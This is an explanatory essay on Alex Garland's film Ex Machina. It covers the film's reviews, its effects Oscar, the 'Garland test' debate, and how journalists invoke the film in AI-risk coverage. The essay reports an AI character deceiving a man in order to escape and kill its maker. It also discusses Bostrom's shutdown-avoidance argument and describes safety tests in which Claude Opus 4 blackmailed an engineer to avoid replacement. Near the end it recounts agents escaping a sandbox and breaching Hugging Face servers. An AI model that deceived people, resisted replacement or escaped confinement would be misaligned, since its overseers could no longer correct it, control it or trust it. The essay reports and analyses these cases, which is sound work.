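# The reception of Alex Garland's Ex Machina and its influence on how the public pictures AI risk

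## What happens in Ex Machina, and how critics and the Academy received it

The British novelist and screenwriter Alex Garland wrote the science fiction film *Ex Machina* and made his debut as a director with it. Its central character is Ava, a robot who persuades a young programmer to help her escape from the internet company founder who built her and keeps her locked up. The film premiered in London in December 2014 and opened in American cinemas in April 2015. Since then, journalists and AI researchers have often mentioned it when discussing AI risk, the danger that AI systems do serious harm. Whether it has changed what the public thinks about that danger is harder to establish, and much of the argument depends on details of the plot.

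### The plot

Caleb Smith (Domhnall Gleeson), a programmer at Blue Book, the world's most popular search engine, wins a staff lottery to spend a week with the company's reclusive founder, Nathan Bateman (Oscar Isaac), at a remote house that doubles as a laboratory. The only other person there appears to be Kyoko (Sonoya Mizuno), a servant who never speaks and who, Nathan claims, understands no English. After Caleb signs a non-disclosure agreement, Nathan tells him that he has built an artificial intelligence with a woman's face and figure and wants Caleb to judge whether she is conscious.

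Caleb talks with Ava (Alicia Vikander) through a glass partition in daily sessions, while Nathan watches on cameras. The conversations become flirtatious, and Ava puts on a wig and a dress and tells Caleb she would wear them on a date with him. She also asks whether someone will switch her off if she fails the test. Caleb answers that it isn't up to him, and she replies, "Why is it up to anyone?" A reviewer for the science fiction magazine Strange Horizons found her reply devastating. Ava also causes occasional power cuts, which shut down Nathan's cameras but lock the doors. During one of them, she warns Caleb that Nathan is a liar.

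Caleb then learns that Nathan plans to upgrade Ava after the test and wipe her memory. He gets Nathan drunk, steals his security card and finds footage of earlier robots, all female and all held captive. Kyoko peels back some of her skin to show him that she is a robot too, and Caleb is so shaken that he cuts open his own arm to check whether he is human. He promises Ava that he will reprogram the house so that the next power cut opens the doors.

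Nathan has heard all this through a battery-powered camera. He tells Caleb that he did not win anything. Nathan picked him for his emotional profile, as a man who would want to rescue Ava, and the real test was whether she could use him to escape. Nathan thinks she has only pretended to like Caleb and has passed the test. He does not know that Caleb suspected the eavesdropping and has already changed the locks' programming.

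The power fails and Ava walks out. Nathan knocks Caleb unconscious and breaks off Ava's forearm. Kyoko stabs Nathan in the back and he strikes her down, but Ava pulls out the knife and kills him with it. She repairs herself with parts and skin from the older robots until she looks entirely human. She leaves Caleb locked inside, shouting, and takes the helicopter meant for him. In the last scenes she is at a busy city intersection, which she had told Caleb she wanted to see, and she disappears into the crowd. Garland leaves unclear whether she felt anything for Caleb and what she means to do next.

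The story therefore combines deceptive AI and AI escape, which AI researchers worry about separately. A deceptive AI leads people to false beliefs in a way that serves its goal, and an AI escapes when it gets out of the physical or digital confinement its makers set. Ava escapes by deceiving a sympathetic man, who is the weak point in her confinement. She does not need superhuman strength, and Nathan beats her easily until Kyoko steps in.

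### Nathan's version of the Turing test

Caleb's job is not strictly a Turing test, though Nathan introduces it as one and most reviewers repeated the phrase. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a judge should exchange typed messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine and try to tell which was which. He adapted the test from a parlour game in which the judge has to tell a man from a woman by their written answers. Turing thought that if judges could not reliably pick out the machine, there would be little left to ask about whether it thinks. The machine must be hidden so that the judge cannot mark it down for its looks.

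Nathan removes the screen that hides the machine in an ordinary Turing test. Caleb objects that he already knows he is talking to a machine. Manohla Dargis of The New York Times singled out this objection in her review, which also ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *The droid of his dreams*. Nathan dismisses the objection and asks how Ava makes Caleb feel. He claims Ava would easily pass the ordinary test, so the interesting question is whether a person who can see that she is a machine still comes to feel that she is conscious. AI researchers, including Murray Shanahan, who had advised on the script, later took up this idea as the "Garland test".

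Turing's test measures how well a machine imitates human conversation, while Nathan's measures how the judge reacts to the machine, and people react warmly to many things that have no inner life. Nathan's secret test, whether Ava can talk her way out, measures her skill at predicting and steering one lonely man. Nathan takes success at that as proof of consciousness, but a system could in principle be very good at steering people and have no experiences at all.

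Reviewers blurred these distinctions about as much as Nathan does. In Time, Corliss (2015) described the Turing test as a way to determine whether the android is self-aware. In the Los Angeles Times, Turan (2015) called Caleb's task a kind of Turing test of whether Ava has real emotions or simulates them. These early reviews therefore presented the Turing test to many readers as a test for machine consciousness, which Turing did not design it to be.

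The film's promoters came closer to the original Turing test than the film did. At the South by Southwest festival in March 2015, they created a profile for Ava on the dating app Tinder, using Vikander's photograph. Users who matched with her exchanged messages without knowing what they were talking to, and she then directed them to the film's Instagram account.

### Reviews

Critics liked the film a great deal. On Rotten Tomatoes, 92% of 289 reviews are positive, and the audience score is 86%, from more than 50,000 ratings. The 92% is the share of critics who recommended the film, so a mild recommendation counts as much as a rave. Metacritic, which averages how favorable the reviews are, gives the film a good but less spectacular score of 78 out of 100, from 42 critics.

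Critics mainly praised the film's acting, design and quietness. Dargis called it "a smart, sleek movie about men and the machines they make". Turan found the story "completely plausible" and credited much of that to Vikander, a trained ballet dancer whose precise movements look half human and half mechanical. Corliss considered it the year's most seductive "high-IQ drama". He also thought Garland was experimenting on the audience as well as the characters, since viewers come to see Ava as a woman in danger about as quickly as Caleb does, and then find out how reliable that view was.

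Many of the same critics placed the film in a long line of stories about creators and their creations. Corliss cited *Frankenstein* and *The Island of Doctor Moreau*, Dargis cited Pygmalion and *Metropolis*, and Mike Scott of the New Orleans Times-Picayune complained that the film felt "an awful lot like the same story" as Mary Shelley's. This matters for any claim about the film's influence, because viewers who left the cinema uneasy about artificial minds may well have already picked up that unease from older sources.

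Most complaints concerned the last act. Ignatiy Vishnevetsky gave the film a B- in The A.V. Club's *Ex Machina is smart sci-fi that loses its way*. He admired the first two thirds as a film of ideas but wrote that it then took "an arbitrary left turn into the territory of corny slasher thrillers". Steve Dalton of The Hollywood Reporter wrote that the story "ends in a muddled rush" and leaves too many questions open. Kimberley Jones (2015), in the Austin Chronicle's *Ex Machina*, saw a pattern in which Garland's earlier scripts, such as *Sunshine*, also faltered near the end. Even Dargis, who recommended the film warmly, noted that Garland "in time ditches science and philosophy for romance and action".

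These critics have a point, since the knives do belong to a different sort of film. But the escape follows from Nathan's test, which Ava could pass only by getting out, and Vishnevetsky himself conceded that the ending has some motivation. The complaint is also a little awkward because the scenes these critics liked least contain most of the film's images of an AI doing harm, while the first hour is a melancholy drama about whether a machine can feel.

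The film did well at the box office for its size, grossing about $38 million worldwide on a $15 million budget. The United States accounted for $25.4 million, or around three million tickets at the average American price of the time, which is a small audience by the standards of studio science fiction. Universal, which distributed the film elsewhere, had passed on the American release and left it to A24, then a young independent distributor. Garland had wanted to work on this scale. He told Scientific American that he had to make the film cheaply to pitch it at the intellectual level he wanted.

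### The dispute over gender

Nathan, a rich man, builds a series of robots that look like beautiful women, locks them up, and designs the latest one to appeal to his employee Caleb, who wonders whether she was modelled on his taste in pornography. Critics disagree about whether Garland shows this to criticise it or because he and his audience enjoy it.

One of the bluntest attacks, published in The Conversation in 2015, was that the film is really about a male fantasy of the perfect, subservient sex robot. On this view, the AI is incidental and the drama comes from an old male fear, "a woman who fights back and asserts her independence". That would make the film's nearest relative *The Stepford Wives*, the horror story in which the men of a town replace their wives with docile automata. MaryAnn (2015), in *Ex Machina movie review* on the site Flick Filosopher, was just as hostile, but she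 objected to what she called a "cartoonish dichotomy about men" and found nothing fresh or true in it.

The film's defenders start from the same facts as its detractors. Corliss read it as "a caustic meditation on the power that men believe they have over women", in which Nathan thinks he owns Ava and Caleb thinks rescuing her will make her his. Nick Jones, in the journal Science Fiction Film and Television in 2016, accepted that the film equates women with machines but argued that Garland does so to criticise the equation and the masculine culture that Nathan and Caleb share. He pointed out that Turing's test, which grew out of a game about telling men from women, had already made the same link. The critic at Strange Horizons took a middle position. The film fails the Bechdel test, which asks whether two women ever talk to each other about something other than a man, but this reviewer found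 Nathan's control over Ava more disturbing because she was designed as female.

The reading of the film as a critique of the male gaze fits the plot better, at least for Ava. Both men assume that they understand her and suffer for it, and she is the only one of the three in the final scene. But the film can still be read as indulging that gaze, because its trick works only if the audience is attracted to Ava too. Andrew Whitehurst, the visual effects supervisor, said in a 2015 interview, later republished as *The VFX of Ex Machina* (Edwards, 2021), that viewers "had to believe that a human could fall in love with her". Turan meant it as praise when he found the scene in which Ava puts on clothes as erotic as an undressing scene in an ordinary film. The same shots can both criticise the male gaze and let viewers enjoy it. The critical reading also fits Kyoko much less well, since she is silent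 throughout, stabs Nathan when he has already overpowered Ava, and does not escape.

If The Conversation's reading is right, *Ex Machina* is a poor guide to AI risk, because Ava's motives are those of an abused woman and we could learn little about software from them. But the feminist reading doesn't require that conclusion. Nathan wrongly thinks that building Ava's mind lets him know it and keep it. He would also be wrong to think this about any other machine able to deceive him, whatever it looked like.

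### The Oscar, and how Ava's body was made

Garland's screenplay was nominated at the Academy Awards of February 2016, and the film won Best Visual Effects. Almost nobody had expected the win. The favourite was *Star Wars: The Force Awakens*, which had cost $200 million. The other losing nominees were *Mad Max: Fury Road* ($150 million), *The Revenant* ($135 million) and *The Martian* ($108 million), according to The Week's *Ex Machina scores huge upset by winning a Best Visual Effects Oscar*. According to Moviefone's *'Ex Machina' Is the Lowest-Budget Visual Effects Oscar Winner Since 'Alien'*, Garland's $15 million film had the smallest budget of any winner since *Alien* (1979), whose $11 million budget was far larger after adjusting for inflation.

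Four people shared the award. Whitehurst had overall charge. At the London effects company Double Negative, Paul Norris supervised the clean-up and final assembly of the images, and Mark Ardington led the building of the digital skeleton that moved Ava's body. Sara Bennett, of another company, Milk, led the work on Ava's brain, the set extensions and the monitor screens. fxguide's *Ex Machina wins Oscar for Visual Effects* noted that she was the second woman to win the award.

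Their method followed from a six-week shoot with 15 to 25 camera set-ups a day, which left no time to put up and light green screens. Bishop (2015), in The Verge's *More human than human*, got the fullest account of it from Whitehurst. In outline it went like this:

1. The designers worked up Ava from paintings by the comic book artist Jock. Whitehurst banned them from looking at other robots, and they studied racing-car suspension, modernist sculpture and human anatomy.
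2. Vikander wore a grey mesh bodysuit on set. Black rubber bands at the neck, waist and limbs marked the places where costume would give way to digital body, as Ardington (2015), in *Ex Machina*, a technical talk, explained.
3. Garland shot each scene as an ordinary conversation between two actors. Then the actors stepped out and the camera operator repeated the same move on the empty set.
4. Artists laid the digital robot over Vikander and matched its pose to hers frame by frame.
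5. They kept her face and hands, and usually her feet, painted out most of the rest, and used the empty shot to restore the background that should show through her.
6. They lit the digital parts to match the set and added slight movements of muscle and cable. When a test render left these out by accident, Ava looked stiff.

The fourth step was the hardest, especially when Ava kept still, because nobody stays completely still. Whitehurst told StudioDaily in *Building a Believable, Transparent Fembot Required Hand-Tracking Actress Alicia Vikander* (2016) that one long shot took a single artist three months. In his interview with Bishop, he said the film had about 800 effects shots, some 350 of them of the robot. Edwards gives lower numbers, just over 300 and another 250.

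We can only guess why the Academy's members preferred this to spaceships. Whitehurst suggested backstage that the film stood out because Garland had asked for something subtle: "we were less rather than more" (Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, *88th Oscars Backstage Interview Transcript*). He was less sure in *Andrew Whitehurst Talks Oscar Gold and 'Ex Machina'*, where he told Sarto that the room had seemed livelier for *Avengers: Age of Ultron* when the shortlisted films showed their reels. The prize was for craft, so it is not evidence that the voters found the film's account of AI convincing.

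The film has remained well regarded. Members of the Writers Guild of America voted its screenplay the 50th best of the century so far in 2021, and New York Times readers ranked the film 142nd in a similar poll in 2025. The effects team's image of Ava, a human face on a see-through body, now appears in news pages about AI that have nothing to do with the film. Viewers can always see that Ava is a machine, but this seems to do little to stop them from responding to her as a person. Even Whitehurst, who knew which parts of her were effects, told StudioDaily that he forgets she is an effect after the first scene.

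## What AI researchers and philosophers said about the film

The film grew out of a disagreement between Garland and a friend with a deep interest in neuroscience. The friend sided with people such as the physicist Roger Penrose, who think that consciousness involves something science does not yet understand, and that understanding it will show why no machine could be conscious. Garland told Scientific American that he instinctively disliked this conclusion but knew too little to argue with it, so he started reading about AI.

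One of the books Garland read was *Embodiment and the Inner Life* (2010) by Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London. Shanahan treats consciousness as a physical phenomenon and expects scientists to keep explaining it without reaching a metaphysical barrier. Garland had the idea for *Ex Machina* while trying to follow arguments of this kind.

### Shanahan's advice

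Garland emailed Shanahan out of the blue, and they met for lunch. Shanahan became known as the film's scientific adviser, but he played down his role in Y Combinator's podcast interview *Ex Machina's Scientific Advisor* (2017). He recalled that the script was about 95% finished when he first read it and that he corrected only "a few little phrases". They met several more times during filming to talk about AI and consciousness. Shanahan also wrote the code that appears on Caleb's screen as he breaks into the security system. It computes prime numbers and uses them to print the ISBN of Shanahan's book. People on Reddit later complained about his coding style.

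A more important correction probably came from someone else. Garland told Scientific American that one of the people he had asked to challenge the script pointed out that a real Turing test has to be blind. In response, he wrote the speech in which Nathan dismisses the ordinary test, which introduced the idea in the film that philosophers have admired most. Garland did not name this reader, but Shanahan says he had no input on how the test unfolds.

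Shanahan and Garland disagreed about the ending. The published screenplay includes a stage direction to show the world as Ava perceives it when she speaks to the helicopter pilot, with waveforms and facial recognition vectors fluttering across the screen. The shot was meant to look "utterly alien". The film-makers tried a rough version in an early cut but dropped it. Shanahan thinks they didn't believe it worked on screen, but he still considers the direction very significant. The shot would have made it harder for viewers to assume that Ava's mind resembles their own, although she might still be conscious and able to suffer.

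Garland kept a different moment, which pushes viewers the other way. On her way out of the house, Ava looks back and smiles, with nobody there to see it. Shanahan told him to cut the smile because it was too human. In *Alex Garland*, a 2020 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Garland said he kept it because he thought smiling to yourself, unobserved, was the best available sign of an inner life, which made the smile "the answer to the test". He was slightly bothered that nobody had ever noticed this, and suspected that people had taken the smile for gloating.

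The smile is at most suggestive evidence that Ava is conscious. Nathan built her partly from data gathered through people's phones, and a machine that had learned from millions of faces to smile when things go well might also do so when alone. The smile does count against the idea that she only puts on expressions for people she wants something from. Shanahan liked the film for leaving open whether Ava is conscious as we are, conscious in some alien way, or not conscious at all, though the question would have been more open without the smile.

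### The Garland test

Shanahan uses the name "Garland test" for Nathan's question of whether someone who knows that Ava is a machine still feels that she is conscious. In *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, Shanahan (2024) noted that the test is neutral about whether the machine really is conscious. Caleb knows that Ava is a robot and falls for her anyway, which shows that her behaviour was good enough to have this effect on a lonely young man whom Nathan had picked for his susceptibility. A more sceptical visitor might have failed her on the same evidence.

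Sources differ on who coined the name "the Garland test," but Shanahan should get the credit. He was already saying "I call that the Garland test" in 2017, and he traces the idea to an essay he wrote for the magazine Aeon in 2016. You On AI's *The Garland Test*, an entry in an online guide, wrongly credits Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex who studies consciousness, and dates the term to his 2025 prize essay. Seth has helped to spread the name, and Seth (2023) sent his Twitter followers to Shanahan's Aeon essay for more on the test.

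Seth had made the main point before the test had a name. He reviewed the film for New Scientist in January 2015 and loved it ("Everything about this movie is good"). What he admired most was Nathan's change to the rules. In his review, Seth argued that it exposes the Turing test as "a test of the human, not of the machine". He also liked the film's use of two thought experiments from philosophy:

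- In John Searle's Chinese Room, a computer answers written Chinese so well that it convinces a Chinese speaker, and the question is whether it understands anything.
- Mary, a scientist, knows every physical fact about colour but has only ever seen black, white and grey. The question is whether she learns something new when she first sees red.

The reviewer at the philosophy blog Conscious Entities also thought that Garland had a good grasp of the issues about machine consciousness. Both reviewers praised the film's philosophy of mind, and Seth did not discuss in his review how likely an AI would be to deceive its makers and escape.

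Seth's review makes clear that whether Ava is conscious depends on the theory of consciousness one accepts. He mentions the philosopher Daniel Dennett as one of several thinkers who regard consciousness as in some sense an illusion. For them, calling ourselves conscious means roughly that we have certain beliefs about our own mental states, so we would want to know what Ava believes about her own mind. Searle held that consciousness is a biological property, so we would want to know what she is made of. Caleb's sessions could shed some light on Ava's beliefs but very little on whether her brain has the right biology.

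Seth returned to the test in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, an essay that the magazine Noema published in January 2026. He argues that consciousness is more likely a property of living things than of computation. A simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet, and he thinks a simulated brain would feel nothing unless consciousness is a kind of computation, which he doubts. He admits that this is a minority view and that he could be wrong. He brings in the Garland test because he expects machines to seem conscious long before any are, if any ever are. He compares their effect to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length still look unequal after you measure them. People might similarly keep feeling that an AI is conscious after they have decided that it isn't. Seth worries that people would then either give such systems rights they don't need and find it harder to switch them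 off, or train themselves to be callous towards things that seem to suffer.

Seth gives the real example of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who announced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was conscious and had feelings. LaMDA passed the Garland test with Lemoine because he believed this even though he worked on the system and knew what it was. LaMDA had no face or body, and Lemoine, unlike Caleb, had not been recruited as someone likely to be fooled.

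Shanahan and Seth agree on what the test measures but disagree about what else there is to know. Shanahan follows the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought that we treat other people as fellow creatures because of how they behave, without inferring from evidence that they are conscious. Shanahan thinks Caleb comes to treat Ava the same way. In his 2024 paper he argues that once we know all about a thing's behaviour and mechanism, there is no further hidden fact to discover. Caleb's infatuation alone would not settle the matter, because Shanahan has in mind something more like the recent change in attitudes to octopuses. That change took years of diving with them and studying their nervous systems, a report that found they met seven of eight criteria for sentience, and a British law in 2022. Ava could at least be a candidate for such a process because people can meet her in a world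 they share, but Shanahan thinks a chatbot without a body could not.

In Seth's view, Ava could pass the Garland test with everyone on Earth and still feel nothing. But his doubts apply less directly to her than to a chatbot, because they concern ordinary digital computers and Nathan makes Ava's brain out of a gel. Seth leaves open the possibility that other kinds of hardware could be conscious.

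Bart Selman, an AI researcher at Cornell University, had a simpler explanation of why such a test is easy to pass. In Splinter's *'Ex Machina' is the best movie about artificial intelligence in 40 years* (2015), he said that people are easily fooled about what others think or feel, so a machine may well fool them too. He pointed to how owners read human qualities into their pets. Garland largely agrees. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that humans are "empathy machines" and bad judges of consciousness, and that someone could build a machine that seemed convincingly conscious but was known not to be, which is hard to reconcile with his confidence in the smile.

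### Two readings of Ava

Garland found that people's reactions to the film depended heavily on the assumptions they brought to it. Many saw the story of an "evil robot who murders two men and escapes". He had meant to write about a conscious being, imprisoned by people, who made some value judgments about how to get out. Asked whether Ava is good or evil, he said she is good.

He holds this view about machines in general as well as about Ava. When the interviewer from Scientific American suggested that the film shows we won't be able to control AIs, Garland replied that we shouldn't be trying to, because sentient machines would have rights. In January 2015 a group of leading AI scientists had met in Puerto Rico and signed a letter promising, as he understood it, to make AIs do what we want. Garland responded, "yeah—provided they're not self-aware". In The Independent's *Alex Garland's 'Ex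 Machina'* (2015), he compared the ethics of making a conscious machine to those of having a child. He accepted that AI is potentially dangerous, as nuclear power is, but he rather likes nuclear power, and he was more uneasy about the size of the big technology companies. He had not set out to make viewers more afraid of AI. His other adviser, the geneticist Adam Rutherford, told The Independent that Stephen Hawking, who had warned that AI could end the human race, didn't know what he was talking about.

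Most of the plot supports reading Ava as a captive. A human prisoner in her position could lie to the jailer with a clear conscience, and probably to the jailer's employee as well. Even her killing of Nathan is fairly easy to defend, since he has just maimed her.

Ava's treatment of Caleb is hard to justify, because when she leaves him behind the locked door, Nathan is dead, she is free, and Caleb has risked a great deal to help her. Perhaps she fears that he would give her away, or has no reason to trust anyone who came to the house to test her. Garland has discussed her morals only indirectly. He compared her to a fifteen-year-old boy who stabs someone after a terrible childhood. We judge the boy differently once we know his history, Garland said, but we would also be wary of making him president. He doubted that Ava would make a great president either, though he said he would vote for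 her over Boris Johnson.

The alternative is to see Ava as a system that pursues a goal and uses charm because it works. This reading draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, a few months before the film. Bostrom argued that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any final goal and that, whatever the goal, it would usually have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it could not achieve the goal once it was off. His best-known example is an AI that destroys humanity to make paperclips, which it could do without hating anyone or feeling anything. Splinter's reviewer, Daniela Hernandez, described Ava in similar terms, as "a fantastic pattern-recognition machine" that uses search engine data to work out which gestures produce which emotions.

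This reading easily explains Caleb's fate. He was useful to Ava until the doors opened, after which he was a witness. The dress, the wig and the warning about Nathan also make sense as steps toward escape. Her trip to the city intersection fits less well. She could have gone anywhere, but she went where she had told Caleb she wanted to go, so at least one of the wishes she shared with him was apparently sincere. A defender of the reading could reply that a crowd is a good place to hide, or that watching people was always part of her goal.

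Garland thinks Bostrom's idea fits a different film. He called HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, "a version of the paperclip", because HAL only wants to complete its mission. PopMatters' *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, also named HAL as the closest thing in cinema to what Bostrom describes, and grouped *Ex Machina* with films that imagine the AI threat on a human level. Ava is not superintelligent, since she loses a fight with Nathan and needs Caleb to reprogram the locks, but the argument about being switched off applies to any system that can plan ahead and knows it has an off switch.

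The philosophy blog Language Is Things We Do (2015) asked where Ava's desire to survive comes from. Animals want to live because they evolved, but nobody in the film explains why a machine should mind being switched off. This is a bigger problem for Garland's own reading than for Bostrom's account, on which Ava needs only some other goal that she couldn't achieve if she were switched off. If she is a frightened captive, as Garland reads her, we have to take it on trust that Nathan somehow built a creature that can be afraid.

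The two readings may be closer than they look. In *Consciousness In Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, a short essay that does not mention the film, Shanahan separates being aware of the world from being able to suffer. He finds it easy to imagine a machine with human-level intelligence that does everything "coldly and without feeling", but then he doubts this, because a system with complex goals can be thwarted. If someone thwarted it at every turn, we might have to say it was suffering, even if it could feel no pain. He suspects we won't know what to say until we have such machines in front of us.

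Caleb ends up locked in whether Ava is a person or a cold planner, but which she is changes what Nathan did wrong. If she is a person, he should not have locked her up, and if she is a cold planner, he should not have let anyone like Caleb near her.

### Objections from researchers and lawyers

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, objected to the idea that someone like Nathan could build an AI alone. He told Popular Science in 2015 that a film scenario in which "some isolated guy in Alaska" builds a working AI that nobody else is close to is "completely impossible", according to Business Insider's *It's impossible for someone to build a super-intelligent robot in their basement*. He said that AI is one of the hardest scientific problems of our time and that not even a large company could solve it alone.

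In his 2020 interview, Garland more or less conceded that the film's lone inventor is implausible. He said he is sceptical of the whole idea of the lone genius and that his television series *Devs* is partly a critique of it. He described *Ex Machina* as a thought experiment with four people in a house, which stops being believable once you ask who made the machine parts and whether they knew what the parts were for. Shanahan had been more generous to the premise in 2015, when he told *The Independent* that the necessary breakthroughs might be happening in the basement of some research institute.

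LeCun's objection has little bearing on Ava's deception of Caleb, which depends on her abilities and his weaknesses, however many engineers built her. It does apply to her escape, because Nathan has no colleagues to notice the power cuts, question his plan or come looking for him. A large laboratory would have more people watching Ava, although she would also have more people to manipulate.

Other critics said that a robot in the shape of a woman gives people the wrong idea of what AI is. In March 2015, Channel 4 News called the film "a dangerous diversion in the AI debate" and thought it showed how limited our conceptions of AI are. Some of the film's supporters partly agreed. On a 2015 podcast from the investment firm a16z, Shanahan said that future AI might well be an "ambient presence" on the internet rather than a physical robot. Azeem Azhar, a technology writer on the same programme,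 complained about the white plastic mask that represents AI on so many film posters and book covers. He contrasted it with Tesla's cars, which learn from one another, making it hard to say where their intelligence is. Shanahan told Y Combinator that a human-like AI with a body makes a better story.

This is a fair criticism of Ava as a picture of AI, but a less fair one of how she escapes. She escapes mostly by talking, and the Lemoine case suggests that a machine can win a person's sympathy through text alone.

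The law professor Ryan Calo disputed Garland's views on rights. Garland had said on the radio programme Marketplace that if a machine asked you not to switch it off, and you had reason to believe it was telling the truth, you would pretty much immediately have to give it all the ethical rights that people give each other. In his April 2015 Forbes piece, *What Ex Machina's Alex Garland Gets Wrong About Artificial Intelligence*, Calo replied that our laws assume beings with human bodies and limits. He imagined a self-aware AI that claims the right to reproduce, which for software means copying itself, and whose copies then ask for the vote. He argued that a program able to copy itself without limit would soon outnumber all other voters, so we would have to deny it either reproduction or the vote, both of which we regard as basic rights.

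Calo is right about the word "all". But his example does not show that we may switch the machine off whenever we like, and a legislature could forbid that without giving the machine a vote. Calo made a similar point to Splinter, saying that we will need new rights and norms because "human rights won't do". Garland's claim has another weak point. He asks for reason to believe that the machine is telling the truth, and Caleb thought he had that. Calo's example does not address this problem because it supposes that nobody can discredit the machine's claim to be self-aware.

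## How journalists use the film, beside Her and The Terminator

When Blake Lemoine announced in June 2022 that Google's chatbot LaMDA was conscious, many people on Twitter thought of *Ex Machina*. In the Independent article *Google engineer making ‘sentient AI’ claim sparks joke among film fans*, Chilton (2022) quoted several of their tweets, including "Basically the plot of Ex Machina" and "Ex Machina intensifies". The jokes make sense only to readers who remember that Caleb went to judge a machine and fell for it, so Chilton added a short plot summary.

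Others compared the same story to different films. *Google's 'sentient' AI* (2022), published two days later by the German broadcaster DW, cited *2001*, *Westworld*, *Blade Runner* and *Short Circuit*, but not *Ex Machina*. DW chose HAL, the computer in *2001*, because LaMDA had told Lemoine that it was afraid of being turned off. Lemoine himself had told LaMDA that it reminded him of Johnny 5, the robot in *Short Circuit* (1986) who has to convince people that he is alive. The choice of film decides much of the argument in advance, because comparing Lemoine to Caleb implies that a machine fooled him, while comparing LaMDA to Johnny 5 implies that Lemoine was the first to notice someone who needed help.

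### Deceivers and seducers

Over the next few years, journalists often passed up chances to mention Ava. In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot threatened some users and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. *Ex Machina* seems like a natural comparison, but PhilSTAR Life's *Microsoft's Bing has a new AI chatbot* (2023) opened with HAL, Samantha from *Her* and Griot, the AI assistant in *Black Panther: Wakanda Forever*.

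Ava appeared in coverage of the safety tests that AI companies published in 2025. *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators* (Urbain, 2025), written for the news agency AFP, described the general pattern. In the best-known test, the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 invented emails suggesting that a newer model would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. In 84% of runs, Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the engineer dropped the plan to replace it.

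Satyen K. Bordoloi, a screenwriter with a column on the Indian site Sify, opened his piece on this test with Ava tricking the programmer. He then asked whether Claude was the beginning of Ava. He decided it wasn't, because Anthropic's researchers had set out to provoke the behaviour, and in ordinary use the model was much more likely to plead its case openly. Bordoloi also blamed *Ex Machina*, along with *2001*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, for encouraging "AI doomsayers" to panic. He brought up *Ex Machina* mainly to calm readers, and ended by turning to *The Terminator* and assuring them that Skynet, its military computer network, had not broken free.

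Ava is only a fair match for Claude in this test. Both exploit what they know about one man's private life, but Ava makes Caleb want to help her, while blackmail doesn't require the victim's goodwill. HAL is closer, since he learns from a private conversation that the astronauts may disconnect him and then acts against them. The 2025 blog post *Claude is HAL* drew this comparison after Anthropic found similar behaviour in models from OpenAI and Google. Stone (2025) also opened with HAL in *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, an introduction to the subject for National Geographic's readers.

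Anthropic has since tried to correct this behaviour with fiction. According to The Next Web (2026), the company says that every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on its test for the behaviour, after training on new stories in which AIs make better choices. If the stories are why the scores fell, fiction about AI can affect how AI systems behave as well as what people think of them, though this is not evidence about *Ex Machina* in particular.

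Several writers looking back at the film have identified the danger Ava represents as seduction. InBetweenDrafts' *‘Ex Machina’ at 10* (2025) argued that the most dangerous AI is not the Terminator but "the seductress, the confidante", who tells you what you want to hear. Cahtrine Knudsen's essay *Arbeiderne som forsvant*, published in the Norwegian film magazine Montages in October 2026, discusses how easily people get hooked on machines that play on their wish to be understood. The magazine's one-line summary translates as "Don't reveal that you are a security hole", which describes Caleb's problem well.

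Leo Field, writing in the New York University student paper Washington Square News in April 2025, thought the film had not aged so well. He argued that public fears had moved on from humanoid robots to generative AI taking artists' work, citing, among other examples, the AI-generated posters for Garland's own *Civil War*. In *Alex Garland's Directorial Debut Is Still A Timely Reminder*, written for Inverse's tenth-anniversary coverage, Hill set the danger aside and placed *Ex Machina* among stories in which a robot has to prove it has a mind.

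Anniversary articles are weak evidence that the film has become more relevant, because their writers need a reason for people to read about an old film. For example, in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, The National Interest was already telling readers in *Five Years Ago, 'Ex Machina' Showed Us a New Sci-Fi Nightmare* that the film "will still terrify you".

### The reckless founder

Nathan worries some writers more than Ava does. Joaquin Baerga, a student columnist at the Indiana Daily Student, thought of the film in May 2024 when a friend sent him a video of Ameca, a humanoid robot made by the British company Engineered Arts. Ameca had called humans "a constant source of amusement", which Baerga found unsettling, but he wrote about Nathan, whose arrogance he took as a warning about how much freedom to give AI developers. He linked this to the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed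 in October 2023.

Staniforth (2026), in *Before Marvel's Moon Knight, Oscar Isaac Was The Villain*, called Nathan the Victor Frankenstein of our era. He also cited a 2015 interview in which Isaac said that Nathan has little empathy for human beings, so there is no reason to expect much for Ava. For the Associated Press, Coyle and Bahr (2026), in *AI might be watching you*, wrote that the film is as much about the ego of the AI's creator as about the AI. InBetweenDrafts likewise concluded that the real threat came from the people who own the technology.

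This may be the most useful thing journalists do with the film. Field's objection that robots are out of date doesn't apply here, because a reckless founder is just as much of a problem if he builds a chatbot. Neither *Her* nor *The Terminator* has a character quite like Nathan. The company that sells Samantha barely appears in *Her*, and the engineer whose work leads to Skynet in *Terminator 2* is a decent man who is horrified when he finds out. Garland would presumably approve of this use of the film, since he was more uneasy about big technology companies than about AI.

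### Skynet Day

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped the closed environment in which it was testing them and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The plot of *Ex Machina* is also about an AI's escape, but people named the day of the news "Skynet Day", according to *James Cameron tried to warn us* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026), an Associated Press article. The article compares the agents to HAL, to the alien queen who works out how to use a lift in *Aliens* and to the velociraptors who open a door in *Jurassic Park*. It mentions *Ex Machina* once, in a list with *The Matrix* and *Minority Report*.

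There are some good reasons for this. The agents were software, worked in large numbers, and did not rely on a lonely programmer falling in love with them. They used stolen credentials, as Caleb does when he takes Nathan's security card, but nobody stole the credentials out of sympathy. "Skynet" is also easier to use because it names the machine and may well be roughly familiar to readers who have never seen the films, while "Ava" on its own could refer to anyone.

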